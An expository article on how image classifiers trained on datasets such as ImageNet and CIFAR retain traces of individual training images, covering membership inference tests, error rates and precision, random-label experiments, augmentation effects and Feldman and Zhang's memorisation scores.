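# Traces of training images in classifiers trained on large datasets, and how to detect them

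## What it means for a classifier to remember a training image

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "whippet" or "lakeside". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which do a long series of simple calculations using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training sets the weights from a large collection of labelled pictures. The finished network stores the weights but not the picture files. Even so, it may respond slightly differently to a picture from its training set (a member) than to a comparable picture from outside it (a non-member). Researchers loosely call this remembering the picture. The difference matters to a photographer who suspects a company trained on her work, a patient whose scan may be in a hospital's training set, and a competition judge who wants to know whether an entrant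 trained on the test images.

A classifier usually responds only slightly differently to a picture because it was trained on it. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2018), in *Déjà Vu*, trained two standard networks on a little under half of the ImageNet photo collection and tried to tell training images from other images by the networks' outputs alone. With the usual random flips and crops during training, the better of their two tests was right 68% of the time on one network and 64% on the other, against 50% for guessing. The difference also varies widely between pictures. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated that for about 32% of ImageNet's training images, including the image in training raises the chance that the network labels it correctly by 30 percentage points or more. These tend to be odd views and wrongly labelled pictures. Inclusion changes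 much less for ordinary pictures.

### Why training favours members

Take an image x whose true label is y, and let p be the probability that the network gives to y. This is the network's confidence in the label. The loss is −log p, using the natural logarithm: it is 0 when p is 1, about 0.7 when p is 0.5, and about 4.6 when p is 0.01, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. Training is a long series of small corrections that lower this number. At each step the training program picks a small batch B of images at random, works out how the loss on those images would respond to a change in each weight, and moves every weight slightly in the direction that brings the loss down:

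θ(new) = θ − η · Σ ∇ℓ(x, y), summed over the images in B

Here θ is the weights, ℓ is the loss, ∇ℓ is the slope of the loss with respect to the weights, and η is a small constant that sets the step size.

Only members contribute to the training loss. The loss on a non-member also falls, but only because the image resembles members in some way. The trace comes entirely from this difference, and it is probably faint because each image has only a small part in training. In the ImageNet runs of Sablayrolles and colleagues, training made 90 passes over roughly 590,000 images in batches of 256. Each image therefore contributed to 90 of some 200,000 updates, sharing the batch with 255 others each time.

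Accuracy can hide much of the effect. In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 tiny pictures in ten classes. The networks labelled 99.94% of their training images correctly and 93.63% of unseen ones, a generalisation gap of only about six points. But the average loss was 0.0032 on the training images and 0.2272 on the unseen ones, 71 times as high. These losses correspond to confidences of 99.7% and about 80% in the correct class. The averages don't mean that every unseen image stands out, because much of the 0.2272 probably comes from the 6% of unseen images that the networks got wrong.

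Tests often work with a third quantity, the logit, log(p/(1−p)). Most well-fitted images have confidence near 1, and the logit spreads that region out. A rise in confidence from 0.99 to 0.999, for example, moves the logit from 4.6 to 6.9. The logit is also convenient statistically. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, trained many networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and found that the logits these networks gave any one image roughly followed a bell curve, while the confidences and losses did not.

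### ImageNet and data augmentation

Much of the evidence on large classifiers comes from a subset of ImageNet, usually called ImageNet-1k, that was used in a yearly competition and has kept the same classes since 2012. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes how the organisers built it. They queried web search engines in several languages and paid online workers to vote on whether each photograph showed the thing its label named. The dataset has 1,000 classes and 1,281,167 training images, between 732 and 1,300 per class. It also has 50,000 validation images, 50 per class, and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers keep secret. When they checked 1,500 of the test images by hand, they found 5 wrong labels.

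Researchers commonly report accuracy on the validation images because the test labels are secret. The validation images can also serve as non-members, but they are an imperfect match for the training images. The organisers took the training images from the existing ImageNet and gathered the validation and test images separately, by the same method. A network could therefore respond differently to the training and validation sets partly because the sets differ, and not only because it trained on one of them. A stricter design draws members and non-members from the same 1.28 million images, as Sablayrolles and colleagues did, but that leaves fewer images to train on. Carlini and colleagues trained their ImageNet classifier on half the set, and it reached 100% accuracy on its training images and 65% on unseen ones. That 35-point gap is large, and results from such half-size runs may well overstate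 the trace in a classifier trained on all the images with a better recipe.

Data augmentation is the most common way to narrow the gap. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) defines an augmentation as a natural change to an image that preserves its class, such as a small shift, a mirror flip, a rotation or a change of contrast. The training program typically applies a new random change each time it uses an image. Over 90 passes, the network therefore trains on dozens of slightly different versions of a photograph and perhaps never the exact original, which makes it harder to fit the peculiarities of that file.

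### What "memorisation" refers to

Researchers use "memorization" to mean several different things, and the survey *SoK* (Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis, 2023) tries to unify many of the definitions. Three of them matter for classifiers, and much of the apparent disagreement comes from confusing them.

One way a classifier can remember a training image is by storing an arbitrary label for it. If an experimenter shuffles the labels so that they have nothing to do with the images, a network can fit them only by learning each image's label individually. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, cites the finding that ordinary training methods reach over 90% training accuracy on ImageNet even when every label is random. This shows that networks have the capacity to memorize arbitrary labels, but not that they use this capacity in the same way when the labels are correct.

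Under Feldman's definition, a training method memorises an image's label if a network trained with the image gives that label and a network trained in the same way without it is unlikely to. The memorisation score is the difference between the two networks' probabilities of giving the label. A plain photograph of a tabby cat should score close to zero if the training set has hundreds of similar ones, because the network can learn the label from those. A wrongly labelled image is the clearest case of a high score, since no other image in the set supports its label. Feldman shows that the average score over a training set equals, in expectation, the generalisation gap, so a large gap implies that the network memorised many labels, while a small gap still allows a minority of images to have high scores. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that about 1% of ImageNet-1k's training images duplicate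 another one, and such an image can have a low score simply because its duplicate stays in the set when it is removed.

The weakest and broadest sense of remembering is a statistical trace, meaning any difference a test can detect between the network's responses to members and non-members. Suppose a network labels an image correctly with confidence 0.99 when the image is left out of training and 0.999 when it is included. The label is right either way, so the memorisation score is zero, but the logit rises by 2.3. A network can therefore leak membership even when its answers don't depend on any one training image. Whether a test can detect the rise depends on how much the image's logit varies between training runs for other reasons.

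Sablayrolles and colleagues distinguish explicit from implicit memorisation. Explicit memorisation is what a network stores when it is trained to remember, for instance to output "yes" for 10,000 chosen photographs and "no" for all others, or to reproduce random labels. Implicit memorisation is a by-product of ordinary training for classification. They treat explicit memorisation as an approximate upper limit on implicit memorisation, because a network that cannot store a set of images when trained to do so is unlikely to store all of them when trained for something else. Ordinary training may fall far short of this limit.

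### The membership game

Measuring a trace requires an exact definition of what it means to find one. *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues, 2017) defines this as a game, and Carlini and colleagues use the following version.

1. A referee draws a training set from some source of labelled images and trains a classifier on it.
2. The referee flips a coin. On heads the referee picks an image at random from the training set, and on tails a fresh image from the same source that is not in the training set.
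3. The tester receives the image and its true label, may query the classifier, and may draw more images from the source.
4. The tester guesses "member" or "non-member" and wins if the guess is right.

A procedure for making that guess is called a membership test, or a membership inference attack in the literature. Yeom and colleagues show that the tester can learn nothing about the coin from the image alone, because both branches draw from the same source. Any success beyond 50% must therefore come from the classifier. This no longer holds when members and non-members come from different places, since a tester could then win by recognising the style of a collection. The game also favours the tester, who knows the true label and can draw enough images from the source to train similar networks for comparison.

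Yeom and colleagues also found that overfitting is enough to let a tester win the game more often than chance, but that it isn't necessary. They proved the second point with a training method deliberately altered to reveal membership while the network still generalises well. A small generalisation gap therefore doesn't guarantee that membership stays hidden. The proof doesn't establish how much ordinary training reveals.

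### Error rates and the worth of a positive result

A membership test's true-positive rate is the share of members that it labels as members, and its false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it labels as members. Instead of these two rates, early studies mostly reported the share of correct guesses in the coin-flip game, which equals one half plus half the difference between the two rates.

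Carlini and colleagues object that this average hides whether a test can identify anyone with confidence. They compare two imaginary tests. One identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right about each person with probability 50.05%. Both are right 50.05% of the time on average, but only the first reliably exposes anyone. On a CIFAR-10 network with 92% accuracy on unseen images, a real test that called an image a member when its loss was low was right 60% of the time. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where membership should have been most certain, it was right only 48% of the time. Among the 1% with the highest loss, its non-member guesses were all correct. The network had fitted nearly all its training images, so a high loss indicated a non-member, but a low loss could just as well come from an easy image outside the training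 set. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test found no members.

That is the case for judging a test by its true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. One more quantity decides what a positive result is worth, and the fair coin hides it. Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*, replaced the coin with an arbitrary prior probability of membership, on the ground that members are usually a small part of the pool. Their example is an epidemic: the training set holds the patients admitted to a hospital, and the non-members are the rest of the city. What counts then is precision, the share of positive results that are correct. If π is the share of members among the candidates,

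precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Take a test that catches 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, and a pool in which 1 candidate image in 100 is a member. Among a million candidates there are 10,000 members, of which the test flags 100. It also flags 0.1% of the 990,000 non-members, which is 990 images. Of the 1,090 flagged images, 100 are members, so a positive result is right about 9% of the time. With equal numbers of members and non-members the same test would be right 91% of the time. The quick way to see this is through odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of membership by TPR/FPR, here by 10, and odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 1 to 10.

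Published precision figures also fall when members make up a smaller share of the candidates. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) recomputes the precision of well-known tests for a pool with 10% members, and one early test on CIFAR-100 falls from 97% to 78%. A lower false-positive rate restores most of the lost precision. In the review's compilation, the test that Carlini and colleagues proposed detects 0.85% of ImageNet members at a false-positive rate of 0.001%. If 1 in 100 candidates were a member, about 90% of the test's positive results would be correct.

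Such a rate is hard to achieve outside the laboratory, where the tester cannot set the threshold by looking at the target's known members. Jebreel and Sánchez instead set it using shadow models, networks that the tester trains in the same way as the target on known data. On CIFAR-10 networks trained with strong measures against overfitting, they aimed for a false-positive rate of 0.001% but got 0.033% on average, with wide variation between networks. Precision averaged 91% when 10% of the candidates were members and 67% when 1% were.

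## Memorisation in networks that overfit

Traces of training images are easiest to see in a network that fits those images far better than unseen ones. In the extreme case, researchers train a network on labels unrelated to the images, so it can fit them only by memorising each image's label. This leaves much stronger traces than ordinary training does. Experiments of this kind in 2016 and 2017 drew much of the current attention to memorisation.

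### Random labels

In 2016, the usual explanation for why neural networks do well on unseen images was that the network's design or regularisation keeps them from simply memorising the training set. Regularisation means measures that discourage too close a fit to the training data, such as data augmentation, weight decay (which pulls every weight towards zero) and dropout (which switches off random parts of the network at each training step).

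Zhang, Bengio and colleagues tested this explanation in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They replaced the label of every training image with a random one and trained with the same settings as before. Two pictures of frogs might now be labelled "truck" and "ship".

On CIFAR-10, a network with 1.65 million weights learned 100% of the random labels but classified only 9.78% of the test images correctly, about what guessing gives with ten classes. With the true labels, still without regularisation, the same network reached 100% on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, a larger network learned 95.20% of the random labels. A random choice among 1,000 classes carries about 10 bits of information, so this network had stored close to 12 million bits unrelated to the content of its 1.28 million training images. Training on random labels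 took longer than training on true labels by only a small constant factor. The networks also fitted images of pure noise, and began to converge sooner on these than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because noise images differ more from one another than photographs of the same class do.

Regularisation made less difference than the usual explanation predicted. With dropout and weight decay, the ImageNet network still learned 91.18% of the random labels. With true labels, removing all regularisation cut its accuracy on unseen images from 77.84% to 59.80%, still about 600 times the rate of guessing. Augmentation alone raised it to 72.95%. The random-label runs on ImageNet did not use augmentation, so they don't show how well a network can memorise when its training images keep changing.

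These results showed that some theorems in learning theory guarantee nothing about such networks. The theorems bound a model's error on unseen images by its training error plus a term for its complexity, which is commonly measured by how well the model can match random labels. When a network matches them perfectly, this term is so large that the bound excludes no possible error rate. Zhang and colleagues also proved that two layers and 2n + d weights are enough for a network to give any chosen outputs to n images of d pixel values each. The proof projects the images onto a line, where each lands at a different point, and assigns one unit of the network to each image. Each unit becomes active just before its image's point and changes the slope of the output enough to reach that image's target. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, this takes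 about 102,000 weights, while the networks in the experiments had between 1.2 and 1.7 million.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still presents it as a puzzle that a perfect fit to real labels usually does not harm generalisation, even though the same networks can fit random labels perfectly.

### Simple patterns first

Zhang and colleagues had shown that networks can fit random labels, which left open whether networks also memorise data with real labels. Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) argued in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* that they mostly don't. In one experiment they trained a network for a single pass over the data, from 100 different random starting points, and counted how often each image was misclassified. With real data, many images were right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. With noise images, the differences between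 images were no larger than chance would produce. This suggests that real images share patterns, and that the images which fit those patterns are easy from the start.

In a second experiment, part of the training set carried random labels. Accuracy on unseen images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network went on to fit the random labels. The network had learned the general patterns first and the exceptions later. Arpit and colleagues also measured how much each training image affected the network's later loss. In a small test on 1,000 handwritten digits, only some real images had a strong effect, but almost all images did when the data were random. This fits Feldman and Zhang's later finding that only a minority of ImageNet's images have high memorisation scores.

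Arpit and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with real and with random labels, using several kinds of regularisation at many strengths. Dropout limited memorisation best, particularly when combined with training on images altered to fool the network. It could greatly reduce how much of the random labelling the network learned while leaving accuracy on real, unseen images about the same. These results are consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding that networks can generalise without regularisation. Regularisation can still slow down memorisation, which is the effect that matters for membership tests.

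Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks on the same random labels for CIFAR-10, changing only the starting weights. All 20 agreed on the training images. On unseen images they gave confident answers that differed between networks, with the predicted labels spread evenly over the ten classes. Networks trained on the true labels mostly agreed on unseen images too. Networks that memorise random labels therefore appear to learn no common rule that carries over to new images, and their training images are about as easy to tell apart from unseen ones as they could be.

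Arpit and colleagues found that larger training sets take more passes to memorise, but Attri and Guth found that they take fewer. The curve Attri and Guth fitted for random labels gives about 59 passes for 3,125 images and about 36 for all 50,000. The difference probably comes from the set-ups. Attri and Guth's main network had capacity to spare, while Arpit and colleagues used a different type of network and images partly replaced by noise, and they expected the time to grow as the set approached the limit of what the network could hold. Attri and Guth ran each configuration only once, and for noise images the effect disappeared on the larger sets when they increased the batch size along with the dataset.

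A network that learns patterns first can still store details of single images afterwards. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) looked for such details in a classifier trained on the correct ImageNet labels. They gave every training image an extra random label, one of 100,000, and trained a single additional layer to predict it from the network's internal representation of the image. This layer had no influence on the training of the rest of the network. By the end of training, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly. The layer failed when trained on top of a network with fixed random weights, so its success must come from the network's ordinary training.

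The classifier in this experiment was strongly overfitted, and mirror flips were its only augmentation. It labelled about 93% of its training images correctly and about 67% of unseen ones. The additional layer was also large, with roughly 77 million weights. The 70% therefore measures how well the network's description separates one training image from another, whereas a membership test depends on a difference between training images and comparable images from outside the set.

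### Storing a chosen set of images

When labels are random, an unseen image has no correct answer. Sablayrolles and colleagues set a task closer to a membership test. They chose n images at random from a pool of N = 15 million tiny photographs and trained a network to output "yes" for the chosen images and "no" for the rest. Each pass over the data contained all the chosen images and an equal number of others newly drawn from the pool. Accuracy was also measured on an equal mix of chosen and other images, so guessing scores 50%. They first removed duplicates from the collection, about one image in ten, because otherwise a photograph and its copy could have had opposite answers.

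There is a standard way to count how much information such a task involves. The number of ways to choose n images from N is the binomial coefficient, and naming one particular choice takes the base-2 logarithm of that number in bits. When n is much smaller than N, the coefficient is close to Nⁿ/n!, and Stirling's approximation for n! then gives

C(n) ≈ n · log₂(N/n) + n / ln 2

For n = 20,000 and N = 15 million, N/n is 750 and its base-2 logarithm is about 9.55. The first term is about 191,000 bits and the second about 29,000, for a total of 220,000 bits, or 11 bits per image. Doubling the number of chosen images nearly doubles the total, while doubling the pool adds only one bit per image.

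Sablayrolles and colleagues compared this with the number of weights in the network, assuming that a network can store roughly one bit per weight. This assumption goes back to David MacKay, who derived a capacity of two bits per weight for a single-layer network. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a measurement of the same order, about 0.78 bits per weight, for small Transformers (the type of network behind language models) trained on random labels. There is less theory to draw on for the convolutional networks in these image experiments. According to *Memorization Capacity of Invariant Convolutional Neural Nets* (2026), researchers have not yet studied the memorisation capacity of these networks very well.

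Sablayrolles and colleagues built three small networks, called TinyNets, with 90,000, 300,000 and 2 million weights. As n grew, accuracy fell smoothly around the point where C(n) equals the number of weights. For TinyNet-2, which has 300,000 weights, that point is at roughly 28,600 images. At 20,000 images, where C(n) is 220,000 bits, the network was right 90% of the time.

The formula matches the network less closely than it appears to, however, because C(n) is the number of bits needed for a perfect list. A list that may wrongly include one outsider in ten needs only about log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 bits per image, since it has to narrow the pool only tenfold. For 20,000 images that is about 66,000 bits. At 90% accuracy, TinyNet-2 was probably using only about a fifth of a bit per weight. The formula is best treated as a rule of thumb for where accuracy starts to fall.

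Augmentation made the task harder. When the training program also flips the images and shifts them by up to one pixel in each direction, each image has 18 versions (two mirror images times nine positions), and the network must give the same answer for all of them. TinyNet-2 could then identify about 10,000 images with 90% accuracy, down from 20,000. If it had stored each version separately, it would have identified only about 1,100. The drop was much smaller because the versions resemble each other, so a network that has learned one has mostly learned the rest.

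Sablayrolles and colleagues ran the same experiment on full-sized networks, training ResNet-18, ResNet-101 and VGG-16, then standard image classifiers, to recognise sets of 10,000 and 100,000 photographs. The photographs came from YFCC100M, a collection of 99.2 million photos not assembled for classification. The networks learned the task, and the longest run took four days on four graphics processors. VGG-16 and ResNet-101 needed about the same number of training passes for either set size. Random flips increased the number of passes for the two ResNets, at most doubling it. VGG-16, which has the most weights, generally converged faster and handled crops better.

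These networks were well below the limit. If the pool is the whole collection, the formula gives about 1.1 million bits for 100,000 photographs, and ResNet-18, the smallest of the three, has 11.7 million weights. After it had learned 10,000 images, the filters in its first layer still looked like noise, although they normally develop into smooth detectors of edges and colours. Sablayrolles and colleagues think the network had so much spare capacity that it hardly needed to change these filters from their random starting values. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to explain why ordinary training leaves only faint traces.

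A network can also be deliberately trained to memorise a set of images and still classify well. Yeom and colleagues do this with an altered training method. For every training image, the method uses a secret key to compute a few meaningless images and a meaningless label for each, and adds these to the training set. Anyone with the key can later compute the meaningless images for a given photograph and check whether the network gives them the expected labels. With ten classes and three meaningless images per photograph, a photograph that was not in the training set passes the check about one time in a thousand.

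### Two simple tests

In ordinary training nobody asks the network to answer "yes" or "no" for membership, so a tester has to read membership from the network's usual output. The simplest rule is to call an image a member if the network labels it correctly. Let p_train be the share of training images that the network labels correctly and p_test the share of unseen images. In the membership game, a fair coin decides whether the tester receives a member or a non-member. The rule is right about a member whenever the network's label is correct, and right about a non-member whenever it is wrong, so

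accuracy = ½ · p_train + ½ · (1 − p_test) = ½ + (p_train − p_test) / 2

The correctness test is more accurate than guessing by exactly half the generalisation gap. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, the network trained on random labels had a gap of 95 points, so the test would be right 97.5% of the time. With true labels and no regularisation, the gap was 40 points and the test would be right 70% of the time. With all the regularisation, the gap was 14 points and the test would be right 57% of the time.

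Yeom and colleagues proved a more general version. Suppose the loss is always between 0 and B, and the tester answers "non-member" with probability equal to the loss divided by B. The true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate then equals the average loss on unseen images minus the average loss on training images, divided by B. If the loss is 0 for a correct label and 1 for a wrong one, this reduces to the gap formula.

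The formula assumes that each candidate is equally likely to be a member or a non-member. Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) point out in *White-box vs Black-box* that if only a share λ of the candidates are members, the accuracy becomes λ · p_train + (1 − λ)(1 − p_test). With 1% members and the 40-point gap above, the correctness test is right only about 41% of the time, while always answering "non-member" would be right 99% of the time.

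The correctness test ignores how confident the network was. A finer rule computes the loss on the image's true label and calls the image a member if the loss is below a threshold τ, which is the same for all images. Let F_train(τ) be the share of training images with a loss below τ, and F_unseen(τ) the share of unseen images. The same reasoning as before gives

accuracy = ½ + ½ · (F_train(τ) − F_unseen(τ))

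The best threshold is the one where the two shares are furthest apart. This largest difference is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, and the best possible accuracy is one half plus half that distance. Sablayrolles and colleagues use the same distance to test whole collections of images.

Yeom and colleagues tried a version that needs only one query per image and the average training loss, which developers often publish, as its threshold. On small networks it caught more than 99% of the members. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its precision was 87.4% on CIFAR-100, 69.4% on CIFAR-10 and 50.5% on handwritten digits. An earlier test that needed hundreds of shadow models had reached more than 99% on CIFAR-100, 72 to 74% on CIFAR-10 and 51.7% on the digits. The two tests had similar precision except on CIFAR-100, and both were little better than chance on the digits, where networks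 barely overfit.

There is also a theoretical argument for using the loss. Sablayrolles and colleagues assume in their 2019 paper that training ends at weights θ with a probability proportional to exp(−L/T), where L is the total loss on the training images and T measures how random the training is. Under this assumption, and for given other training images, the tester's log-odds that image z was a member are

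(τ(z) − ℓ(θ, z)) / T + log(λ / (1 − λ))

Here ℓ(θ, z) is the loss of the trained network on z, and τ(z) is the typical loss on z of networks that did not train on it. The weights enter only through the loss, so if the assumption holds, a tester who can read every weight has no advantage over one who knows only the loss.

The argument doesn't fully justify a single threshold, because τ(z) is different for each image and low for easy ones. On a small CIFAR-10 network this made little difference on average, with the single threshold right 77.1% of the time and a separate threshold for each image right 77.6% of the time. The gap is much larger when the tester can accept only very few false positives, and the single threshold works poorly there.

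### Augmentation as a dial

Sablayrolles and colleagues applied both tests to two large classifiers, ResNet-101 and VGG-16, each trained on about half of ImageNet-1k. They trained three copies of each network that differed only in augmentation. One had none, one had mirror flips and random shifts of up to five pixels, and one had flips and stronger random crops. The formula above gives the gap in the table from the accuracy of the correctness test.

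| Network | Augmentation | Generalisation gap | Correctness test | Loss threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | none | 53 points | 76.3% | 90.4% |
| ResNet-101 | flips, small shifts | 39 points | 69.5% | 77.4% |
| ResNet-101 | flips, stronger crops | 31 points | 65.4% | 68.0% |
| VGG-16 | none | 55 points | 77.4% | 90.8% |
| VGG-16 | flips, small shifts | 43 points | 71.3% | 79.5% |
| VGG-16 | flips, stronger crops | 28 points | 63.8% | 64.3% |

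Without augmentation, a single number per image was enough to distinguish training images from other images 90% of the time, even though the labels were correct and the networks had not been trained to memorise anything. This accuracy fell as augmentation increased, for much the same reason that augmentation reduced how much TinyNet-2 could store.

Augmentation also reduced the loss threshold test's lead over the correctness test, from about 14 points on both networks to 2.6 points on ResNet-101 and half a point on VGG-16 with flips and stronger crops. At that setting, knowing only whether the network classified an image correctly works almost as well as knowing the loss, so most of what the threshold test detects is the difference in accuracy between training images and unseen ones. That difference is probably larger here than in a classifier trained on all the images. The fully regularised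 ImageNet network of Zhang and colleagues, for example, had a gap of 14 points.

Part of the fall may also be due to the limits of the test rather than a weaker trace. *How Does Data Augmentation Affect Privacy in Machine Learning?* (2020) proves, under an assumption about how the trained weights are distributed, that the best test against a network trained with augmentation uses the losses on all the altered copies of an image. A test that uses only one loss per image discards some of this information. The 68.0% and 64.3% are therefore better read as the results of one simple test than as the most that any test could find.

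Newer experiments with a stronger test, which compares the target with shadow models, also show that training images are harder to detect when networks overfit less. Rahmani, Jafari Siavoshani and Rohban (2026), in *Generalization and Membership Inference Attack a Practical Perspective*, trained networks on half of the 60,000 CIFAR images. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the test detected 19.56% of the training images when there was no augmentation and 0.18% when they combined all their augmentation techniques. Accuracy on unseen images rose from 76.55% to 89.15%. The gap between training and test accuracy did not fully explain detection, though. The network trained with mirror flips alone had a slightly larger gap than the one without augmentation, 26 points against 23, yet the test detected only 4.52% of its training images.

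Early stopping, which means ending training before the fit is complete, had a similar effect in the same study. The test detected 0.16% of the members when the network had reached 86% accuracy on its training images, and 18.28% when it had reached 100%. Unlike augmentation, stopping at the earlier point clearly reduced accuracy on unseen images, by about 8 points.

Too much augmentation can also lower accuracy on unseen images. In CIFAR-10 experiments by Jebreel and Sánchez, with only crops and flips, the average loss on unseen images was 714 times the average loss on training images, and their test detected 8.47% of the training images. With a mixture of six alterations, the ratio fell to 1.35 and the detected share to 0.78%, but accuracy on unseen images fell from 93.03% to 91.31%.

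The accuracy above 50% in the ImageNet table reflects the weak form of memorisation, the statistical trace. The networks were trained with measures against overfitting and on correct labels, which they could learn largely from shared patterns. Even so, the loss threshold was right 64 to 68% of the time, which means that at the best threshold the shares of members and non-members below it differed by 29 to 36 points. This is weak evidence about any single image. If the 36-point difference came from 90% of members and 54% of non-members falling below the threshold, for example, a low loss would multiply the odds of membership by only 1.7. A network trained on random labels gets nearly every member right and nearly every non-member wrong, so a correct prediction is almost conclusive evidence of membership.

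## How much single images matter to a classifier trained on ImageNet

A network depends on some of its training images far more than on others, and a single loss threshold does not account for this. The memorisation score measures how much the network depends on each image. Feldman and Zhang estimated it for the whole ImageNet-1k training set, and researchers still check newer methods against their published scores.

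### Estimating the score

Written as a formula, the score of image i in a training set S is

mem(i) = P(correct after training on S) − P(correct after training on S without image i)

where "correct" means that the network gives image i the label it carries in the dataset. The probabilities cover the accidents of training, such as the random starting weights.

Measuring the effect of each image by retraining without it is impractical for a large dataset. Estimating one image's effect with an error of about 0.1 takes on the order of 100 training runs without that image, or five million runs for 50,000 images and about 128 million for ImageNet. Feldman and Zhang instead left out many images at once. They trained a ResNet-50 (a widely used image network) on a random 70% of the training images and repeated this 2,000 times with fresh draws. Each image was in about 1,400 of the subsets and missing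 from about 600, so the same 2,000 networks gave estimates for all 1.28 million images.

Suppose that 1,400 networks trained on a photograph and 600 did not, and that 1,330 of the first group (95%) and 240 of the second (40%) label it correctly. The photograph's estimated score is 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. With this many networks, the chance error on the estimate is about 0.02, and Feldman and Zhang's general bound puts the typical error below 0.05 for any image. Shadow-model membership tests also compare networks that trained on an image with networks that did not.

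The proof covers only random error. The estimate can also be biased, because it describes networks trained on about 897,000 images, and a photograph has fewer similar images in such a subset than in the full set. For example, if a photograph has one exact duplicate and no other image supports its label, leaving out the photograph alone changes nothing, so its true score is 0. But the duplicate is also missing from 30% of the subsets, and networks trained on neither copy get the label wrong, so the estimated score is 0.3. Exact duplicates are too rare in ImageNet to matter much here, but the same effect probably raises the scores of images with only a few similar images in the dataset. One reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper asked them to compare their estimates with true leave-one-out values on a small dataset, and considered this necessary despite the computation required.

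### The ImageNet results

About 410,000 of ImageNet's training images, or 32%, score 0.3 or more. When Feldman and Zhang trained without them, accuracy on unseen images fell by about 3.4 percentage points. Removing the same number of randomly chosen images lowered it by about 2.6 points. They think the second drop was smaller probably because most randomly chosen images are easy, and a network does just as well without them.

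The memorised images therefore help accuracy slightly more than average. Removing 410,000 of them lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, which is about 1,700 more errors on the 50,000 validation images and about 400 more than after a random cut of the same size. The ImageNet comparison also used only five training runs per setting. A high score shows that the network needs to train on an image to label it correctly, but most images with high scores seem to help little with labelling others.

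Feldman and Zhang looked for the exceptions by measuring influence, which is how much including a training image in the training set changes the chance that a network labels a given test image correctly. They estimated it from the same 2,000 networks. They searched for same-class pairs in which the training image had a score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. ImageNet has about 64 million same-class pairs of a training and a validation image, and 1,641 met both criteria.

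| Dataset | Strong pairs | Test images in those pairs | Share of all test images | Test images with only one strong training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 35 | 33 | 0.33% | 31 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1,015 | 888 | 8.88% | 774 |
| ImageNet | 1,641 | 1,462 | 2.92% | 1,298 |

Nearly nine in ten of the affected ImageNet test images depend strongly on just one training photograph. Strong pairs of training and test images are rare in MNIST, which fits a dataset whose images vary little and whose classes each have thousands of examples. The pairs are also reasonably stable. Two separate batches of 2,000 networks trained on CIFAR-100 gave 1,095 and 1,062 pairs, and about 82% of each batch's pairs also appeared in the other.

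On CIFAR-100, Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images that belonged to strong pairs, at most 1,015 of 50,000, and retrained 100 times. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 affected test images account for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost, as accuracy on them fell from 72% to 45%. The removed images help the network classify a few similar test images and hardly affect the rest.

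Some of the lookalikes come from how people assembled the datasets. Where the influence exceeds 0.4, the two images are nearly always near-duplicates or part of one series of photographs, and CIFAR-100 has many such pairs. Another reviewer of Feldman and Zhang's paper argued that a rare training image should seldom have a match in the test set, so the effect might largely disappear in datasets without near-duplicates. Near-duplicates can't explain the whole effect, because more than 80% of the influences were below 0.4, and most of those pairs look alike without coming from the same series. But they may have partly inflated the ImageNet figure of 2.92%.

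Scoring each image by how much the network needs to have trained on it to label it correctly understates the network's dependence on groups of similar images. If five photographs show the same unusual scene, a network can label any one of them without having trained on it, as long as it trained on the other four, so each photograph scores close to zero.

### Why memorising rare images can pay

Feldman proposed an explanation for memorisation a year before these experiments. He treats each class as a mixture of many small subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, can be grouped by species, angle and setting, with groups such as close-ups, birds in foliage and birds in the sky. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, forming a long tail. In any training set, many of the rare ones will have just one image.

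When a training image is the only one from its subpopulation, the value of fitting it depends on how common that subpopulation is. If it makes up about one in n of all images, where n is the size of the training set, fitting the image improves accuracy because similar images will probably appear again. If the subpopulation is far rarer, or the image is an outlier, fitting it gains almost nothing. A training method can't distinguish these cases from a single example, so to get the best accuracy it has to fit the useless lone images along with the useful ones.

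Feldman put a price on not doing so. In the simplest version of his model, every image of a subpopulation is identical and

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of lone images that the classifier gets wrong)

τ₁ = E[α²(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹]

Here α is the frequency of a subpopulation, and the averages are over all subpopulations. A subpopulation with frequency α appears exactly once among n images with probability nα(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹. The ratio is therefore the average frequency of the subpopulations that appeared exactly once. On average, ignoring one of them lowers a classifier's accuracy on future images by this amount.

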